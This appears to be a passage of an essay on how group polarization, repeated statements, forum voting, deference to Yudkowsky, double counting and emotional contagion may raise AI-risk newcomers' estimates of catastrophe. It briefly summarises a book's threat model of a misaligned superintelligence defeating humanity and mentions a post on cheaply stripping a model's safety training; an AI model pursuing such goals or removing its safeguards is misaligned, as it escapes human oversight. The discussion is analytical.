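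Depolarization was weaker on popular topics, presumably because people already knew most of the arguments. If the same holds for AI, newcomers' views should change most in their first few months, while the arguments are still new to them, and further discussion should have little effect on long-standing members who have already heard them.

### Comparison with the others in the room

People can also become more extreme without hearing any arguments. According to the social comparison account, people like to be somewhat better than average by their group's standards. A newcomer who thought of herself as unusually serious about AI risk finds that everyone else in the group is at least as serious, so she takes a slightly more extreme position to get back above average. If everyone does this, the average rises. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which participants became more extreme after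 seeing others' positions without discussing them.

People asked "What's your P(doom)?" at a party often answer with just a number, as in those experiments. *The Church of AI*, a report in the student newspaper M-Chronicle on a weekly reading group in Berkeley, describes a network engineer, Matt Kinkele, who carries a red lapel pin that reads "P(doom) > 25%". If a newcomer raises her estimate after meeting five people who know no more than she does, she is probably treating their numbers as a standard to live up to.

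Groups differ in what they consider better than average. Kinkele told the newspaper that rationalists congratulate him on how much thought he puts into his lighting, while other people say it is too much. Among people who admire careful thought, a well-argued 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe might earn more respect than a dramatic 95%. Members would then compare well with others by showing how they reached their estimate, whether or not it was high.

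Researchers argued for years about whether social comparison matters at all. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments are enough to explain the effect. Sanders and Baron thought that comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg pooled the experiments on both theories in a meta-analysis and concluded that both processes occur and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. A reading group can correct a one-sided pool of arguments by adding good objections to the syllabus. That would do little about comparison, but members could write down their estimates before anyone says a number aloud.

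### Saying it again

Both theories are about what people hear. Brauer and colleagues suspected that speaking also matters, because they had already found that people who repeatedly state an opinion become more extreme even without a group. Researchers can't separate the two effects in an ordinary conversation, because people usually hear most about the subjects they talk about most.

The researchers formed 35 groups of four Colorado students who agreed on five political issues, such as national health care or logging in national forests. Within each group, each student had 15 one-minute meetings with the others, one at a time. In each meeting, one student spoke for 30 seconds about the issue on her slip of paper, then the other spoke, usually about a different issue. A fixed schedule made each student state her view on some issues as many as six times and on others once or not at all. How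 often she spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often she heard about it.

Students' views ended up about one point more extreme, on the scale from 0 to 14, on the issues they discussed than on the others. Each time a student stated her own view, it became about 0.09 points more extreme, so six statements added roughly half a point. Hearing more statements from others had no reliable effect. Each additional person a student heard from added 0.21 points, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

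The researchers then transcribed the conversations of 16 groups. Repetition had the strongest effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). A second experiment tested this in freer conversations, with 44 groups of three. In half of the groups, the researchers secretly told one member to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "As Jennifer pointed out earlier". In the other half, that member had to avoid doing so. Each statement of a person's own view added 0.44 points in the first condition and 0.14 in the second, and the smaller figure could have been due to chance. The difference between the conditions was clearly significant only after the researchers removed one group whose members said at least 30 times in 16 minutes that they knew nothing about the issue.

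Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument. A newcomer feels this when she mentions a worry at dinner and hears a senior researcher repeat it approvingly an hour later. She may also have to explain her choice of career to her parents, a funder and old friends, repeating her argument each time. A professional sceptic who gives the same talk every month should become more certain of his views in the same way.

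### Reading groups, parties and fellowships

A reading group on AI risk could combine all three mechanisms, but rationalist groups do not always discuss AI. When M-A Chronicle visited Lighthaven in October 2025, the set reading was a guide to interior decorating, and one table agreed that humanity should pump food through pipes. Elijah Ravitz-Campbell, who was there, guessed that rationalism is about 40% AI. He was almost certain that somebody in the group had a P(doom) of 95% or more, and said that members with extreme beliefs try to convince each other. Kinkele praised the variety of opinion and his debates with people whose morals and ideology he doesn't share at all. This variety should limit polarization, although people who disagree about morals can still lean the same way on AI.

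What people keep to themselves matters, because an argument that nobody voices cannot enter the pool. In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30. Most had some involvement in AI alignment. The visitor wrote short portraits of the experiences of around ten of them, under invented names, and asked each person to check the result. The sample is small and unrepresentative. The visitor chose some stories because they might be typical and others because they were surprising, and filled some gaps with guesses.

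"Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoids asking questions that might sound stupid, because he came to find mentors and fears they would dismiss him. "Fang" wants to face the questions of whether AI alignment work has done more harm than good and which common assumptions about AI are shaky. Most of his friends and colleagues belong to the effective altruism movement, and he fears losing them if he leaves it. "Cato" keeps half-formed ideas to himself because people tear them down before he can develop them. Someone with a vague doubt about the case for doom might well do the same, since a quick-witted listener could easily demolish it.

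People also keep worries to themselves. "Othello" suspects that a friend's work at an AI company might help end civilisation, but finds it too awkward to say so. "Taurus" hides his concerns about Anthropic from friends who work there, partly because he may apply for a job himself. None of the portraits is about someone concealing a low P(doom), so the interviews are evidence that people hold back opinions, but not that those opinions are mostly reassuring.

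The clearest account of steering discussions came from "Aaron", who had run a local effective altruism group before going into alignment. He had seen discussion templates with the conclusions already filled in, and took them to mean that he should lead seemingly open conversations to those conclusions. He also subtly pressured members to support views that he himself didn't fully understand. He told the interviewer that he regretted this, though by the time the portraits appeared months later, he no longer endorsed his account. A fellowship run this way would fix in advance which arguments members hear, while spending a week on the best objections would widen the range.

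One reader of the portraits, who had made only short work visits to the Bay Area, wrote that at nearly every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests came from the reader's own office, and more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism at any given time. The reader had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. In such a scene, a newcomer has many chances to state her view and to hear it from many different people.

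Three of the portraits describe different feelings about doom. "Ajax" tries to imagine how he would feel if everyone he loved were killed, because he thinks wishful thinking would spoil his work. "Antony" keeps returning to scenarios with a very high P(doom) and flinching away from them. "Romeo" felt in his first week that he had come home, because the people around him took the possible end of the world seriously. In such company, a newcomer like Romeo might come to think doom is more likely while feeling less alone with that belief.

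### Votes and rankings

People on a forum take part in a discussion by voting as well as by writing. In an experiment published in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a social news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with a random upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Because the votes were assigned at random, the quality of the comments cannot explain these differences. Users tended to cancel out the random downvotes.

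If a forum also ranks posts by score, a lucky early vote brings a post more readers, and each of them may vote for it. Ranking can also make a majority look larger than it is. Suppose that 70 of a forum's 100 readers are worried about AI and 30 are not. Each reader upvotes 20% of the posts she agrees with and downvotes 5% of those she disagrees with. The average scores are:

- alarming post: 70 × 0.20 − 30 × 0.05 = 12.5
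- reassuring post: 30 × 0.20 − 70 × 0.05 = 2.5

Worried readers outnumber the others by a little over two to one, but alarming posts score five times as high. A newcomer who judges the forum's opinion by its front page will overestimate how worried its members are, even if every post is honest.

On LessWrong, users who have earned more points cast stronger votes, so established members have more influence over what newcomers see. Moderators review every new user's first contribution. These rules keep out many bad arguments, but they give the most power to people who have had the longest time to absorb the community's views. But LessWrong lets users vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which should help a well-argued minority view if voters judge the two separately.

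Some criticism does well on the forum. Katja Grace's list of counterarguments to the basic case for AI catastrophe earned hundreds of points, and so did Quintin Pope's long reply to Yudkowsky. Both writers were already known there, so their success doesn't show how an unknown sceptic would fare.

Online sharing can become one-sided when people fear a technology. *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information* (Cheng and Jin, 2025) traced 388,722 reposts of 2,444 posts about the risks of genetically modified (GM) organisms on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Users mostly shared posts from people with similar attitudes, and this tendency was about two and a half times as strong among opponents of GM organisms as among everyone else. Still, about 20% of the sharing links connected an opponent with a non-opponent. Some of those users may have been sharing a post to attack it,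 and the study did not measure whether anyone became more afraid.

### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

If LessWrong's members only rewarded what they already believed, events outside the site should change its content little. One research team analysed 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers first read a sample and found two ways of writing about danger. Abstract posts were about future AI that escapes human control and destroys humanity in pursuit of its own goals, while tangible posts were about existing models and the people who might misuse them. One tangible post showed that anyone could strip the safety training from a published model for less than $200.

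The researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a program to calculate which set each post resembled more. On 40 test posts, the program matched the agreed verdict of three human readers 85% of the time. It classified 28.5% of posts as tangible before ChatGPT's release and 39.5% after. An analysis that left out doubtful cases still found a shift of 0.41 standard deviations. The shift after GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and less certain. Most authors had written posts of both kinds, so one camp had not simply replaced another. However, very few had written clear-cut examples of both.

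The forum's members evidently respond to outside events. But the researchers classified posts by topic, which doesn't show whether members changed their estimates of the risk. A writer could turn from runaway superintelligence to computer viruses while becoming either more or less worried about extinction. New writers with different interests may also have joined after ChatGPT's release.

### Moderators, rules and dissenters

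Discussion among like-minded people does not always make their views more extreme. In Finland, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä put people with similar opinions on immigration into groups, with balanced background material and a trained moderator. The groups did not generally move to the extremes, and people who began with negative views of immigration became more tolerant. In a later Finnish experiment, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund compared like-minded groups that had this kind of structure with others that talked freely. Views polarized in the free discussions, and the structure largely prevented this. A fellowship can easily provide a moderator and balanced reading, but people talking over dinner in a group house have neither.

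People online also seek out disagreement. In three experiments reported in *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere (2023) showed 320 German students comments for and against alternative medicine. The students preferred to read more about comments they agreed with but to reply to comments they disagreed with, though the second preference was small (0.16 standard deviations).

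However, the students were especially keen to answer opposing comments they considered poor, and their preference for answering opponents disappeared when they thought the comments were good. If LessWrong's users behave the same way, weak objections to AI doom will attract many rebuttals and strong ones relatively few. A newcomer reading the replies could easily conclude that the critics have no better arguments.

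In the third experiment, some students saw a set of 12 comments in which nine opposed alternative medicine. Those who agreed with this majority were more eager to answer dissenters than students who saw a balanced set. Their attitudes also became more extreme than the other group's, by about a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, a barely significant difference. All the students who agreed with the majority were sceptics of alternative medicine, so the result may reflect something about sceptics instead of majorities. It does fit Brauer and colleagues' finding about repetition, since people who rebut a dissenter state their own view again. A worried forum member who regularly answers critics while most readers agree with her may become more certain of her view.

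## Hearing the same pessimists many times

A newcomer may read one person's estimate of the risk in a blog post, then hear it again from two housemates, a podcast and her reading group. The estimate probably comes from a prominent pessimist, a widely read figure in these communities who publicly puts the chance of catastrophe very high. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known. She can reasonably take his opinion into account, since he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone, but it is still one opinion no matter how many people repeat it.

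### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes his claims that survival was "unattainable" and that humanity would not "even try very hard" to solve the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky thought people would struggle to stay motivated if doubling humanity's chance of survival only took it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they aim to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival instead. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance counts the same whether it starts at one in a thousand or one in a million, and he called each doubling a bit of dignity. He also advised people not to pretend that everything was fine, but not to run through the streets wailing either. Anyone who needed to have a breakdown, he wrote, should have it in private or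 with a trusted friend.

The date caused some confusion. Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling the reader to work out what is true. He endorsed a later comment explaining that only the title and that answer were jokes.

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears, and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A popular reply rejected the post's attitude as giving up, whatever the odds. The reply post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing". Readers could evidently accept the same estimate and react to it very differently.

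### Garfinkel on deference

In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to limit the post's influence with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought it was sensible for people new to a subject to defer to others, which means moving towards someone's opinion because they hold it, without checking all their reasons. But he argued that newcomers should not defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the question.

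He believed that a decent number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be. He partly blamed deference to Yudkowsky and other highly visible thinkers, whether direct or through "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are also deferring. He worried most about new members, who may not know how much the experts disagree. He mentioned some troubling anecdotes but did not describe them. His own estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, which he still considered extremely high.

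His case rested on Yudkowsky's past predictions. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having a key insight and building such an AI in a basement with little computing power. Recent progress has instead required enormous computing power and data.

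Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in the post. In a follow-up, he conceded that he had not properly defended his central claim, because he had not weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's early insights and long experience. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples. After commenters showed him a more charitable reading of one, about a mathematical argument for AI risk, he thought he might drop it. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

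Some readers objected to the whole approach. One argued that Yudkowsky had published his reasons at length, so critics should refute those instead of assessing his general credibility. Garfinkel largely agreed when it came to committed researchers. But he pointed out that someone with no background in chemistry and only ten hours to study nanotechnology risk might do best to spend most of that time learning what various experts believe and how much to trust each one. Many newcomers to AI safety have similarly limited time and expertise.

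Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought people already gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but Garfinkel had overcorrected. In Ngo's view, anyone who does pioneering work will make some bad predictions, and more cautious people have clean records partly because they made no big claims. He recommended adjusting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his general outlook considerable weight. Another commenter suggested thinking "we're probably doomed" without adopting the 99% figure.

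Garfinkel took the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" as evidence of deference, since the post contained no substantial new arguments. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on alignment over the previous few months, so people who took the post seriously may have been responding to that writing. Later in 2022, Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The timing makes it hard to separate the effect of his arguments from that of his authority.

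### Several versions of one number

The people discussing how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone disagreed about what his estimate was. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put it at about 99.99%, a figure he later said he had heard second-hand. He reasoned that if the chance is that high, preventing an engineered pandemic from killing everyone matters in only one future out of 10,000, so money for that work does 10,000 times less good than it otherwise would.

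Elsewhere in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, someone guessed that Yudkowsky's estimate was about 95%, and thought that the 99.99% figure assumed no "miracles", meaning no lucky errors in his picture of the problem. Another commenter suggested 96–98%, because an anonymous answer in an earlier survey sounded like Yudkowsky's writing. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

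These figures all sound like near-certainty, but their implications differ greatly. At 95%, the work on pandemics would become 20 times less valuable, compared with 10,000 times at 99.99%. A newcomer who hears "99.99%" from one friend and "about 95%" from another might also think she has heard the views of two different pessimists.

### The 2025 book and MIRI's campaign

Yudkowsky's public position has changed little since 2022, but he now presents it to a much larger audience. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now broad public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development. A year later, MIRI (2025) repeated that trends in the field increasingly pointed to disaster.

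In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument, as Kraus summarises it, begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a large model until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as though it wants things, much as a chess program defends its queen. But the goals it picks up may not be the ones its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to acquire unintended goals in the same way, to have little use for humans, and to win any conflict with them. They want an international treaty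 to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Unlike evolution, engineers can pause training, test a model and change it. They might also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone reveal little about one that could. Kraus replies that they never show why the two kinds of AI should differ so sharply.

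The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. A reader can accept it completely and still have a low P(doom) if she expects governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A friend who retells it as "Yudkowsky says we're all going to die" leaves out the condition.

The book also gives newcomers reasons they can examine for themselves, and criticism of it circulates too. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, responded to one blogger's critical review but also encouraged people to read the review. If a newcomer checks the book's argument and finds it convincing, her estimate should rise, and the isolated twin's would too. Hearing the argument again from four friends who have read the same book should raise her estimate very little further.

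### Counting one opinion four times

Double counting means treating several reports that go back to one source as independent evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

It is easiest to see the size of the error in odds. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then learns that a respected researcher expects catastrophe. How far this should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the researcher would be to say so if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose the ratio is 3. She multiplies her odds by 3:

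1/19 × 3 = 3/19, or about 14%

Over the next month, four friends tell her about the researcher's opinion. If she treats each report as a separate expert's judgement, she multiplies by 3 four times:

1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/19, or 81%

The correct answer is still 14%, because the friends have only told her the same thing four times. If each friend had also checked the argument, their agreement would be further evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for each check, she should reach about 25%.

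Garfinkel's complaint about the track record concerns the size of the likelihood ratio. If a researcher would expect disaster from almost any powerful new technology, he would sound alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous, so his alarm would have a ratio close to 1. Ngo replies, in effect, that the ratio is still well above 1. Even if they agreed on the ratio, newcomers would still go wrong if they applied it four times to the same evidence.

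The same error can also make an estimate of the risk too low. Suppose four colleagues at a software company repeat one famous sceptic's reassurance, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Counting it once lowers a 5% probability of catastrophe to 1.7%, while counting it four times lowers it to less than 0.1%.

Double counting is harder to notice when people report their own estimates instead of naming a source. Ngo distinguished the estimate someone reaches by her own reasoning from the one she holds after taking other people's views into account. He warned that if everyone states only the adjusted estimate, people end up deferring to others who are themselves deferring. Geoffrey Hinton avoided this by giving both figures. Someone who wants to average several experts' opinions should use the unadjusted estimates, because each adjusted one already partly reflects the views of others.

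### Experiments on correlated reports

People make this mistake even when they know where the reports come from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants for accurate estimates of an unknown number. Four computers each produced a noisy but unbiased clue. One group saw all four clues. The other saw the first computer's clue and three messages, each giving the average of that clue and one of the others. The instructions explained this, so participants could work out the original clues.

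For example, suppose the four clues are 90, 10, 10 and 10, so the best estimate is their average, 30. The second group would see 90, 50, 50 and 50. A participant who averaged these would answer 60, because the 90 is counted in every message.

Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it completely). The median was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw separate clues, according to the online appendix. In the example above, a score of 0.68 means answering about 50 instead of 30. In a version where participants earned nearly twice as much on average, the median was similar, at 0.65.

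Simplifying the task made a much bigger difference. When participants had only two pieces of information to combine, the median fell to 0.00, although individuals still varied widely. A newcomer may therefore notice that two housemates are quoting the same essay, but lose track when a dozen people, three podcasts and a forum all draw on it. Her task is also harder than the participants' because nobody gives her a diagram of who influenced whom, but she can ask her friends where they got their numbers.

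*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) suggests one reason for the mistake. In its model, people treat two unknown facts as unrelated when they fail to think through what one would imply about the other. A newcomer who asked herself what her friends would say if Yudkowsky were wrong might realise that they would say much the same thing as they do now.

People sometimes underrate related reports. In Hossain and Okui's experiments (*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, 2019), participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals, but too little to weakly correlated ones. So a newcomer might be too impressed by five friends who repeat one essay, and not impressed enough by five researchers who read it years ago and have since worked on the problem separately.

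*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) explains that if all the signals share some of the same error, even a perfect reasoner with infinitely many signals can learn only so much from them. Combining many people's opinions can cancel out their individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all took from the same essay.

### Repetition without new information

Repetition can also make a claim more convincing without any faulty arithmetic. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible trivia statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session, whether they were true or false, but not for new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

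Knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. In 2018 Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that seeing a false news headline once made it seem more accurate later, but repetition did not make extremely implausible statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", seem more accurate.

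Unlike trivia, "AI will probably kill everyone" is a contested forecast. If someone finds it absurd, as people did the square Earth, repetition may have little effect until an argument makes the idea seem possible. Newcomers also argue about the claim, whereas people in these experiments usually just read the statements. Brashier and colleagues found in 2020 that asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first saw it could prevent the effect, provided they knew enough to judge. Rationalists try to make a habit of such checking, but they can't look up whether AI will cause extinction.

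Later repetitions also have less effect. In experiments published in 2021, Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times, and the second showing raised their ratings of the statements' truth the most. So for a newcomer, the second time hearing about doom may matter more than the fiftieth. These studies measured how true a statement seemed on a rating scale, so they give little indication of how many percentage points repetition might add to someone's P(doom), and none of how much distress it might cause.

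### Friends who keep averaging

The newcomer and their friends also influence one another, and each may consult the same pessimist. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this mutual influence. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

Take three friends whose estimates average 10%. Each gives a weight of 0.5 to his own current estimate, 0.2 to each of the other two friends' and 0.1 to a pessimist who always says 90%. In every round, the friends' mean keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes one tenth from the pessimist:

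new mean = 0.9 × old mean + 0.1 × 0.9

After t rounds, the mean is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9^t. It reaches 18% after one round and 62% after ten, and keeps rising towards 90%, even though nobody offers a new argument and no friend ever gives the pessimist more than a tenth of the weight. Unlike group polarization, averaging never moves anyone beyond the most extreme person's estimate.

The first round is defensible. If the friends think the pessimist deserves a tenth of the weight, they should move to about 18% and stop. Almost all of the later rise is double counting, because they count his unchanged opinion again in every round.

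Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a different rule in 1990, in which people also keep returning to their original opinions. If each friend gives half the weight in every round to his starting estimate, and the other half to the average above, then:

new mean = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × old mean + 0.09)

This settles at about 17%. The result depends heavily on how much weight people give to their starting view.

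| Rounds | No weight on starting view (DeGroot) | One tenth on starting view | Half on starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| 5 | 43% | 35% | 17% |
| 10 | 62% | 43% | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 47% | 17% |
| Eventually | 90% | 48% | 17% |

The evidence suggests that long-standing members return at least partly to their starting views. Under DeGroot's rule, everyone in this example would eventually agree with the pessimist. But the field's leaders gave answers ranging from 5% to 95% in February 2026, and *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes MIRI's estimate of more than 90% as out of line with almost everyone else's. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI also wrote under the "Death with Dignity" post that most people who work full-time on alignment have a far lower P(doom) than he does. Many of these people had been reading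 Yudkowsky for years.

Committed sceptics could also explain some of this disagreement. If each of the three friends shifted 0.1 of the weight on their own estimate to a sceptic who always says 1%, their estimates would converge on 45.5% under DeGroot's rule, halfway between the sceptic and the pessimist. People who listen to different mixtures of sceptics and pessimists would end up with different estimates, even if none of them held on to their starting view.

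Experiments also suggest that the answer varies from person to person. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* cites evidence that people sometimes correct for overlapping information and sometimes ignore it, depending on the setting and the participants. In a 2020 study of learning in networks, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri estimated that about one in ten participants in Indian villages reasoned in a way that avoids double counting, compared with about half of the university students in Mexico City. Most of the rest behaved more like DeGroot's averagers. The study compared averaging with ideal reasoning but did not test whether people return to their first opinion.

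A newcomer may have less of a settled view to return to than an established researcher. If she had never thought about AI before she joined, her 10% was little more than a guess, and she has no particular reason to defend it. The middle column of the table probably describes her better than the right column, though no experiment has measured the weights in a Berkeley group house. But someone who always sticks to a first guess will also respond too little to good evidence.

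### What newcomers say about deference

Soon after "Death with Dignity" appeared, a LessWrong reader wrote that they had read the Sequences and watched Robert Miles's videos but could not assess the technical arguments, so they had to guess which experts were reliable. Most commenters on the site seemed to be telling the reader to expect to die, quit work and borrow money for a machine learning degree.

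The replies were more moderate than that impression. One person described Yudkowsky as a pessimistic outlier even among safety researchers from the same circles, and attributed much of the shift in opinion on LessWrong to his cultural influence, selection and "internet cabin fever". Others pointed out that the reader could help without a degree or a loan, and could apply for a grant. Another person in a similar position noticed that the right blogs could probably have made climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering seem just as urgent, and had become suspicious of how easily clever writers could persuade them.

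A single encounter can frighten someone with no friends in the community. In 2023 the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky about AI. One host warned listeners beforehand not to play the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said the conversation had left him shaken and he wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims. Repeated exposure cannot explain his reaction, although his warning may have primed thousands of listeners to feel the same.

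Meeting the experts can also make people defer to them less. A LessWrong user who writes as Quadratic Reciprocity visited Berkeley and found that prominent safety researchers were less intimidatingly clever than expected and had thought less deeply about their beliefs. The visitor did not accuse them of overrating themselves, but thought that some newer people took their intuitions too seriously and that they did not realise how much weight their casual remarks carried. Several people made confident technical claims that the visitor suspected they could not defend if questioned. Knowing little about who respected whom made it easier for the visitor to form independent impressions, and the visitor thought that having several communities in different places would help others do the same.

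This is one person's account of one visit, and it doesn't include a P(doom) from before or after. But it shows that distress can grow even as trust in experts falls. Quadratic Reciprocity went home with less faith in the experts, yet thought the visit might have made it harder to stop thinking about AI killing everyone.

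## How fear spreads among housemates, friends and colleagues

A newcomer can become more afraid without hearing a new argument or risk estimate. If her housemate comes down to breakfast looking ill after a night of reading about AI, she may feel tense before he explains why. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, the spread of a feeling from one person to another through expression, behaviour or words. It raises distress first, but frightened people may then also raise their estimates of the danger.

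### Mimicry, appraisal and co-rumination

Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson published the best-known account of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* quotes their definition, in which people "automatically mimic and synchronize expressions, vocalizations, postures, and movements" and so come to feel alike. The newcomer copies her housemate's frown and tight voice without noticing, and the feedback from her own face and body gives her a weaker version of his mood. This can happen without anyone mentioning AI. She could catch his tension about an unpaid bill and later attribute it to the news.

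People also read another person's fear as information about danger, which psychologists call social appraisal. In a 1985 experiment, James Sorce and colleagues placed one-year-olds on a glass-topped table with what looked like a drop in the middle, and had their mothers stand at the far side. Fourteen of 19 infants crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none of 17 crossed when their mothers looked afraid. Adults do something similar when they glance at the cabin crew during turbulence. If a researcher who knows a great deal about AI looks scared, his fear may be evidence of danger, but other people can't tell from his face whether it came from an experiment or a bad night's sleep.

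Brian Parkinson and Gwenda Simons looked for both processes in ordinary life. In a study published in 2009, they asked 41 people to keep a three-week diary of decisions that involved someone else. Participants were more anxious when the other person was anxious. Participants' judgements of how risky and important the decision was explained part of this link, as social appraisal predicts, but not all of it. The diaries can't rule out that a risky decision worried both people independently.

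In a 2012 article on worry, Parkinson and Simons wrote that people may worry about the worried person as well as about the problem. They noted that someone who expresses anxiety may want to warn others or to be comforted, and that listeners can respond to the wrong motive. For example, a housemate who says "we're all going to die" after a bad day at work may want comfort but get an hour-long discussion of the alignment problem.

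If the same conversation happens every night, it may become co-rumination, the repeated joint discussion of a problem with a focus on how bad it feels. Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002 in a study of 608 schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. She and her colleagues then followed 813 pupils over several months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships later among both girls and boys, but it predicted increases in symptoms only among girls. Symptoms also predicted more co-rumination later, so each may increase the other.

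These were children talking about their own troubles, and nobody seems to have studied adults talking about extinction. The subject lends itself to the habit, because no conversation between friends can settle it and there is news every week. But a lot of the talk about AI risk in these communities is work. Two researchers who spend the evening designing an experiment discuss the problem repeatedly without dwelling on how it makes them feel.

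Fear that spreads in any of these ways could push up people's estimates of P(doom). In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a distressing story about one death gave higher estimates of how often people die from unrelated causes. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judged risks pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically. A household that is furious with AI companies might therefore give lower estimates of P(doom) than one that is frightened of them. Not everyone's beliefs follow their mood. One member of the community wrote online that part of them feared the whole thing was a group mental illness, but that the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more sensible it seemed to take AI risk seriously.

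### Why friends feel alike

The most famous evidence that moods spread comes from a heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, whose records included participants' friends and relatives. James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis used those records to follow 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003. They reported in 2008 that when a friend living within a mile became happy, a person's chance of being happy rose by 25%. The association extended to friends of friends of friends but did not appear between co-workers.

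Critics pointed out that friends can feel alike for other reasons. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* names the two simplest: people make friends with those who already resemble them (homophily), and friends live in the same surroundings and respond to the same events (shared context). In 2008, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied similar methods to acne, headaches and height among teenage friends. All three appeared to be contagious, though height can't spread between friends. The effects shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for shared surroundings.

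Housemates can be similarly anxious without having influenced each other, because anxious people may choose to live together and because housemates often react to the same news. Suppose five anxious people rent a house together in Berkeley, and an AI company releases an alarming model a month later. All five become more anxious. A researcher who surveyed them would find that their anxiety rose together, even if they had not spoken to each other all month.

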